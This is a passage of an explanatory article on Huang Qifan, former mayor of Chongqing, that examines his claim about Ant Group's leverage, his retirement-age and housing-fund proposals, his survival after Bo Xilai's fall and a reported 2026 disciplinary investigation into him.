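Huang usually rounded the figures, saying that 3 billion had become more than 300 billion through hundredfold leverage. A video of his account spread widely on Chinese social media in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant's stock-market listing at the last moment.

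The multiplication is correct, but the result is the total lent over three years, whereas leverage compares what a company owes at one moment with its capital. A lender that never sold a loan could lend 9 billion yuan for a month, collect the money and lend it again. After 40 months it too would have lent 360 billion yuan, although it never had more than 9 billion outstanding.

Ant's leverage depended on how many of its loans were unpaid at the same time. Forty rounds in a little over three years is about one a month. If the average loan lasted six months, six rounds were outstanding at once, which makes 54 billion yuan, or 18 times capital. If it lasted a year, the figure was 108 billion, or 36 times. Both loan lengths are guesses. Either ratio is far below 100 but far above what the rules for microlenders were meant to allow.

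The calculation also works only if investors pay almost the full value of the loans every time. HackerNoon notes that a bank would normally advance only part of that value, say 70%. At that rate, 9 billion of lending is followed by 6.3 billion, then 4.4 billion, and the total never passes 30 billion. To reach 300 billion in 40 rounds, the lender has to get back about 99% each time. It is hard to believe that sales alone raised that much, because buyers of such securities usually expect the seller to keep a slice that takes the first losses. Profits, new capital and repayments on the retained slices could have made up some of the difference.

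The Chinese commentary account 智谷趋势 (2026) raises a different objection in its essay *黄奇帆落马，哪些“金句”最先翻车？*. It argues that leverage should count only debts for which a company is responsible. Most of the money lent came from partner banks, which owned the loans and took the losses, while Ant found the borrowers and charged a fee.

This is a good description of Ant in 2020. According to the columnist 01 binary, Ant had arranged 2.15 trillion yuan of outstanding loans by that June and held only 1.68% of them, about 36 billion yuan, on its own books. But Huang was talking about an earlier period, when Ant's microlenders made the loans themselves and then sold them. The essay is right that a loan someone else has bought is no longer the seller's debt, but it describes a different business from the one Huang was discussing.

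Caixin (2020) cites a common estimate by other analysts that Ant's lending exceeded 60 times its net assets. With 36 billion yuan of loans on Ant's books, that would imply net assets below 0.6 billion, much less than the 3 billion the lenders started with, so the analysts must have been counting loans that others owned. Their ratio shows how much lending depended on Ant's judgement of borrowers, but Ant would not have had to repay most of that money.

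The practical part of Huang's argument holds up better than the number. In FintecDaily's account, the central bank thought leverage of a hundred times had to stop, the banking regulator found nothing wrong with the lenders' capital, and the securities regulator had no rule on how often a lender could repeat the cycle. Huang's five conditions didn't limit this either. Selling loans on an exchange was a permitted way to raise money, so Ant could meet every condition and still repeat the cycle 40 times.

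Regulators dealt with this in December 2017 by making online lenders count securitised loans on their own balance sheets, subject to a limit on debt (Caixin, *Ant Financial Gains Approval to Issue Securities Backed by Consumer Loans*, 2018). Six months later Huang called for a limit on the number of securitisation cycles and a cap on total financing of ten times capital. The cap makes sense, but lenders could get round a limit on cycles more easily by running fewer, larger ones.

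Ant then relied more on partner banks, and in November 2020 regulators moved to restrict that too. Draft rules reported by Fortune (2021) required an online lender to provide 30% of each joint loan. To keep its 2.15 trillion yuan of lending under these rules, Ant would have had to fund about 645 billion yuan itself.

FintecDaily criticizes Huang for letting Ant into online microlending and then lecturing on the danger. 智谷趋势 says this exaggerates his power, since such lending was an official pilot scheme. Huang also wrote that in June 2014 he had urged the head of the banking regulator to bring peer-to-peer lending under control. He deserves some credit for publicly explaining how a business he had licensed escaped the rules, though he would deserve more if he had said more about the gap in the conditions he set.

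### Striking numbers

The Ant figure fits a pattern that 智谷趋势 sees in many of Huang's best-known remarks, which pair a striking number with a blunt conclusion and leave out the awkward parts. In December 2019, for example, he said that raising women's retirement age from 50 to 60 or even 65 would be worth an extra 1 trillion yuan a year to the pension system. That is 50,000 yuan each for 20 million women, which is plausible if they all keep working. The essay argues that many could not, because employers avoid older women, their health declines, or they look after parents and grandchildren.

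His proposal to abolish the housing provident fund caused a bigger row. Employers and employees both pay into this compulsory savings scheme, at up to 12% of wages each, and members can borrow from it cheaply to buy a home. In February 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Huang said that China had copied the fund from Singapore in the early 1990s and had little need for it now that commercial banks provided most mortgages. He said ending it would save companies and workers 12% of their costs.

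If a worker earns 10,000 yuan a month and both sides contribute the full 12%, the employer and the worker each put 1,200 yuan a month into the worker's own account. If the fund closed, the employer would save 1,200 yuan. The worker would get their own 1,200 back in cash, now subject to income tax, but would lose the employer's 1,200 unless wages rose to replace it. Closing the fund would therefore save the employer money and, at least at first, cut the worker's pay, although Huang presented it as a saving for both.

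Huang's defenders can point out that he discussed subjects most officials avoided. Even 智谷趋势 acknowledges this, citing cities' dependence on land sales and their hidden debts. The Straits Times' *Former right-hand man of purged Chongqing chief Bo Xilai under probe* (2026) describes his repeated warnings about property speculation and borrowing. Retirement policy moved partly towards his position in 2025, when China began gradually raising the retirement age for women workers from 50 to 55 over 15 years.

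The defence also partly applies to the provident fund. Savers earn little interest, and those who never take out a home loan help to pay for the cheap loans of those who do. Huang could have argued this and proposed that employers move their contributions into wages, which would have protected workers but saved companies nothing. He wanted quick relief for business, and the 12% depended on somebody losing the money. That month the government kept the fund but allowed struggling companies to postpone their contributions until the end of June 2020.

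## Relations with party leaders and the 2026 investigation

Chinese journalists called Huang a political *budaoweng* (不倒翁), after the weighted toy that rolls upright when knocked over, and English-language papers called him a survivor. He earned the nickname mainly in 2012, when he kept his job after his party secretary fell from power. 金融界 also connects it with the six party secretaries it says he worked with in Chongqing, including three Politburo members while he was mayor.

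Other accounts say four. The dates show that six is right, since Huang worked in the city from October 2001 to December 2016.

| Party secretary | In office | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| He Guoqiang | 1999–2002 | Head of the CCDI, 2007–2012 |
| Huang Zhendong | 2002–2005 | Committee post in the national legislature |
| Wang Yang | 2005–2007 | Vice-premier, then head of the national advisory body |
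| Bo Xilai | 2007–March 2012 | Life in prison, 2013 |
| Zhang Dejiang | March–November 2012 | Chairman of the national legislature |
| Sun Zhengcai | November 2012–July 2017 | Life in prison, 2018 |

The shorter count includes He, Wang, Bo and Zhang. It leaves out Huang Zhendong, the only one of the six who never reached the Politburo. It also leaves out Sun, probably because it dates from 2012, before he arrived.

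### Bo Xilai's fall

Bo made Chongqing famous for mass singing of revolutionary songs and a harsh campaign against organised crime. Huang, his mayor from late 2009, once described their working relationship as "fish and water". The phrase comes from an ancient ruler who said he needed his chief adviser as a fish needs water.

In early February 2012 Bo removed the city's police chief, Wang Lijun. On 6 February Wang fled to the American consulate in Chengdu and told diplomats that Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, had murdered a British businessman, Neil Heywood. He left the next day in the custody of central government officials. On 15 March the national leadership replaced Bo with Zhang Dejiang, and many people expected Huang to lose his post too.

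Instead, Huang declared his support for Zhang at a televised government meeting. That November the 18th party congress elected him a full member of the Central Committee, the body of about 200 people that formally leads the party between congresses. Chongqing's legislature re-elected him mayor in January 2013. That year, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, he announced that the city had "banished" Bo's legacy and would never again allow the "vanity projects" that had exhausted people and money. He also gave evidence for Bo's trial in August, saying that Bo had proposed Wang's removal without approval from the Ministry of Public Security. His evidence helped the prosecution, which had charged Bo with abuse of power, bribery and embezzlement.

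Reuters attributes Huang's political survival partly to his swift disavowal of Bo, but the remarks it quotes date from 2013, when he already had his Central Committee seat. Huang was quick to support Zhang, but other Chongqing officials were pledging allegiance at the same time, so this can hardly have distinguished him from them.

Peng Peng, of the Guangzhou Academy of Social Sciences, offered another explanation to the South China Morning Post in 2016. He thought Huang had kept to economic affairs and stayed out of the political struggle. That may be true of the songs and the police campaign, but Huang ran the city's budget, so he must at least have helped pay for the projects he later condemned.

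Li Wei, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argued that the party prefers to work with some local officials against its main target rather than remove them all. This is the more persuasive explanation, because Huang helped the case against Bo. The leadership also needed someone to run the economy of a city that had just lost its party secretary and police chief, and few people could have taken over the accounts of Chongqing's investment companies at short notice.

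Huang travelled to the United States in Xi Jinping's delegation in 2015, and Xi praised Chongqing's development on a visit in early 2016. These signs of favour came too late to explain why Huang remained mayor after Bo Xilai's fall in 2012. Despite them, Huang never received the central government post that many people had predicted for him.

### Sun fell after Huang had left

The leadership removed Sun in July 2017, more than six months after Huang had handed the mayoralty to Zhang Guoqing. *Pourquoi Pékin purge l'ancien maire de Chongqing, Huang Qifan ?* (Saillofest, 2026) correctly dates Sun's removal to 2017. The summary above Caixin's first report on the investigation correctly states that Bo fell while Huang was mayor, but wrongly says the same of Sun. Huang faced no public action when Sun fell, although by then he worked for the legislature in Beijing and no longer held power in Chongqing.

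### The announcement of 13 October 2026

The CCDI and the National Supervisory Commission announced the investigation in a single sentence on their joint website. They said Huang, a former deputy secretary of Chongqing's party committee and former mayor, was "suspected of serious violations of discipline and law" and was undergoing disciplinary review and supervisory investigation. Disciplinary review concerns party rules, while supervisory investigation concerns offences by public officials.

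They did not specify any act, date or sum of money. Reuters treats the wording as a euphemism for corruption. It usually is, but party discipline also covers political offences such as disloyalty. Reuters could not reach Huang for comment and did not know whether he had a lawyer.

The last public appearance that Caixin lists was on 8 September, at a shipping and trade forum in Xiamen. 金融界's *重庆原市长黄奇帆被查，已退休10年* (2026) reports that he argued there that China now attracted foreign investors more through its capabilities than through low costs. Yam News repeats a report that he also spoke on 10 October at the launch of a housing development in Zhongshan, and that officers then detained him at Shenzhen airport. The authorities have not confirmed this.

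He was due to give a two-hour lecture on 26 October at a forum held by the Bank of Ningbo's Hangzhou branch. According to Caixin, word circulated on social media that the event was off "for some reason".

Chongqing's party leaders met on 14 October under the current party secretary, Yuan Jiajun. Chongqing Daily, the city's official newspaper, reported that they backed the investigation and told all officials, including retired ones, to take it as a warning. They named finance, state-owned firms, tendering and construction as priorities for further anti-corruption work, and told officials to keep strict control of their relatives and staff.

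Chongqing's leaders also promised to clear away "poisonous influence", a phrase they have used for years about Bo, Wang Lijun and Sun. This time the published report attached no names to it. The phrase may mean that they now count Huang among the city's disgraced leaders, but they have used it so often that it reveals little about the case.

### His son and the reports of family business

Caixin, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities took away Huang's son, Huang Ranfei, around the same time to assist the investigation. This does not mean he is a suspect, and the authorities have not confirmed the report.

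On 15 October, the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao went further and suggested that the case might involve money Huang's family had made in business. This is unconfirmed. According to Yam News's summary, an unnamed source told Ming Pao that Huang's son was implicated, but the theory otherwise rests on inference. Liu Yun, a former official in Changsha, guessed that family dealings were involved because they had been in many other officials' cases. Ming Pao also took the Chongqing leaders' words about controlling relatives as a hint, but party committees routinely include such words in these statements.

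The son worked for three international investment banks from 2005 to 2015, the last of them Morgan Stanley. In 2021 he became an assistant to the chairman of Weiqiao, a textile and aluminium group based in Shandong. 指尖新闻's *被指卷入黄奇帆案？* (2026) describes the Shenzhen factoring company he ran for the group. The company takes over unpaid invoices and borrows against them. In 2026 it pledged invoices worth about 219 million yuan to the Chongqing branch of China Everbright Bank and borrowed about 175 million. Some of the invoices were debts between companies within the Weiqiao group, so if the group ran short of money, both the loan and the invoices securing it could go unpaid.

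That is a credit risk, but it is not evidence that Huang arranged the loans. A sister company in Chongqing borrowed from the Bank of Chongqing, which the city controls, under contracts that began in 2019. Huang had left the city by then, and his son did not appear publicly as a Weiqiao executive until 2021. When 指尖新闻 asked on 16 November whether the son had used his father's connections, an employee of Weiqiao's Shenzhen company replied, "I can't tell you," and added that the investigation would not affect the business.

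A second Yam News article, published on 18 October, links the son to two foreign investments by Chongqing's state firms. Morgan Stanley recommended overseas mining projects to the city in 2009 and 2010, and Chongqing Steel bought control of an Australian iron ore project. The steelmaker could not raise the 2 to 3 billion dollars needed for the project's first phase. The city's grain company planned to buy about 200,000 hectares of soybean land in Brazil, and Chongqing eventually sold the Brazilian business for 383 million yuan.

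The article repeats claims that the son may have acted as a go-between in both deals and may have profited from the Australian one. It cites no contract or payment as evidence. The son joined Morgan Stanley in 2010, the year Chongqing Steel completed its purchase, but thousands of other people worked there. The steelmaker lost 23.8 billion yuan from 2011 to 2016, which coincided with a slump in the industry and the costs of moving its mill. The article does not give the mine's losses separately.

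### The other Chongqing cases

Caixin counted Huang among eight senior Chongqing officials to fall since the party congress of October 2022. The others were Zheng Hong, Xiong Xue, Lu Kehua, Duan Chenggang, Jiang Duntao, Hu Henghua and Luo Lin. Caixin does not present the eight as a single case. Hu, for example, became mayor about five years after Huang left.

The second Yam News article connects Huang to a different group, who worked in the city's finances. Ruan Lu, who had approved financial licences and was known as the "godfather of small loans", came under investigation in April 2026, and Ran Hailing, a former president of the Bank of Chongqing, in June. Xie Wenhui, a former chairman of Yufu, and Wu Jian, a former Yufu deputy general manager who later ran Southwest Securities, came under investigation in September. The article presents these men as parts of a system that Huang built,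 which ran from licences through bank credit and restructuring to the stock market.

Huang built much of this system, and investigators often work upwards from subordinates. But he oversaw Chongqing's finances for so long that almost any investigation of its senior bankers would include people who had worked under him. The article also carelessly reports that Bao Hui, a former head of Chengdu's legislature, came under investigation the day after Huang. The party actually expelled her that day, after an investigation that had begun early in the year. Caixin lists its reports on the small-loan cases as related reading beneath its profile of Huang, which suggests its editors saw a connection, but the published part of the profile does not explain one.

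### What happens next

Cases against officials of Huang's rank usually go through four stages. Caixin's summary of the week of 12–18 October has examples of each.

1. **Investigation.** The CCDI announces the case, as it did with Huang. The supervisory commission can detain a suspect without access to a lawyer for up to six months, or eight if the likely sentence is ten years or more. The period can restart once if investigators find a different serious offence.
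2. **Expulsion.** The party expels the official and sends the case to prosecutors, usually with the first public list of accusations. This happened to Bao Hui and to Wu Hao, a former secretary-general of the national planning agency, on 14 October.
3. **Prosecution.** Prosecutors file charges, often in another province, where the official has less influence. A court in Changsha will try Wang Fengchao, a former mayor of Chengdu, after an investigation that went back 30 years.
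4. **Trial and sentence.** A court sentenced Hu Youtao, a former vice-governor of Jiangxi, to 13 years for taking 43.64 million yuan in bribes over 28 years.

In early December 2026 Huang was still under investigation, and the authorities had announced neither his expulsion nor any charges. The investigation does not establish his guilt, although Chinese courts convict nearly everyone who reaches trial. Bao's investigation took eight or nine months, and at that pace a decision on expelling Huang would come in the summer of 2027.

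Her case may also be relevant to his because, according to Caixin, the accusations against her included improper decisions that caused major financial risks. An official can face accusations over how a city borrowed and invested, as well as over bribes. Wang's case shows that investigators are willing to examine events from well before Huang's years as mayor.

### Why now?

Scholars interviewed by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*中纪委强调只要涉腐就没有“平安着陆”*, 2026) thought the case might be a warning to other retired officials before the party congress due in 2027. Many officials used to assume that nobody would pursue them after they retired, an outcome Chinese commentators call a "safe landing". In a commentary published on 17 October, four days after the announcement, the CCDI declared that no corrupt official could count on one, whatever their rank or achievements, even in retirement. The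 commentary shows how the CCDI wanted other officials to understand the case. It is weaker evidence of why investigators opened it, because the CCDI has repeatedly issued the same warning since 2012.

Saillofest suggests that the investigation may help prepare the change of party leadership at that congress. The timing fits, and the campaign has since reached a far more powerful official. CNA's *From rising star to investigation* (2026) covers the investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, in November. But Chen took that post 21 years after Huang left the city, and nothing published connects the two men. Huang was 74 and held only advisory and teaching posts, so removing him would not open a seat in the leadership. The theory would work only if the real target were one of his allies or patrons, and Saillofest names none.

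Both theories could explain the timing, but neither explains what investigators think Huang did. The reported detention of his son gives some support to the idea of family dealings, and the earlier arrests in Chongqing's financial sector give some support to the idea of misconduct in the city's finances. The second idea has more public evidence, since the authorities have confirmed several of the financial-sector investigations and Chongqing's leaders listed finance and state firms among their priorities. However, neither the authorities nor the city's leaders connected those investigations or priorities to anything Huang had done.
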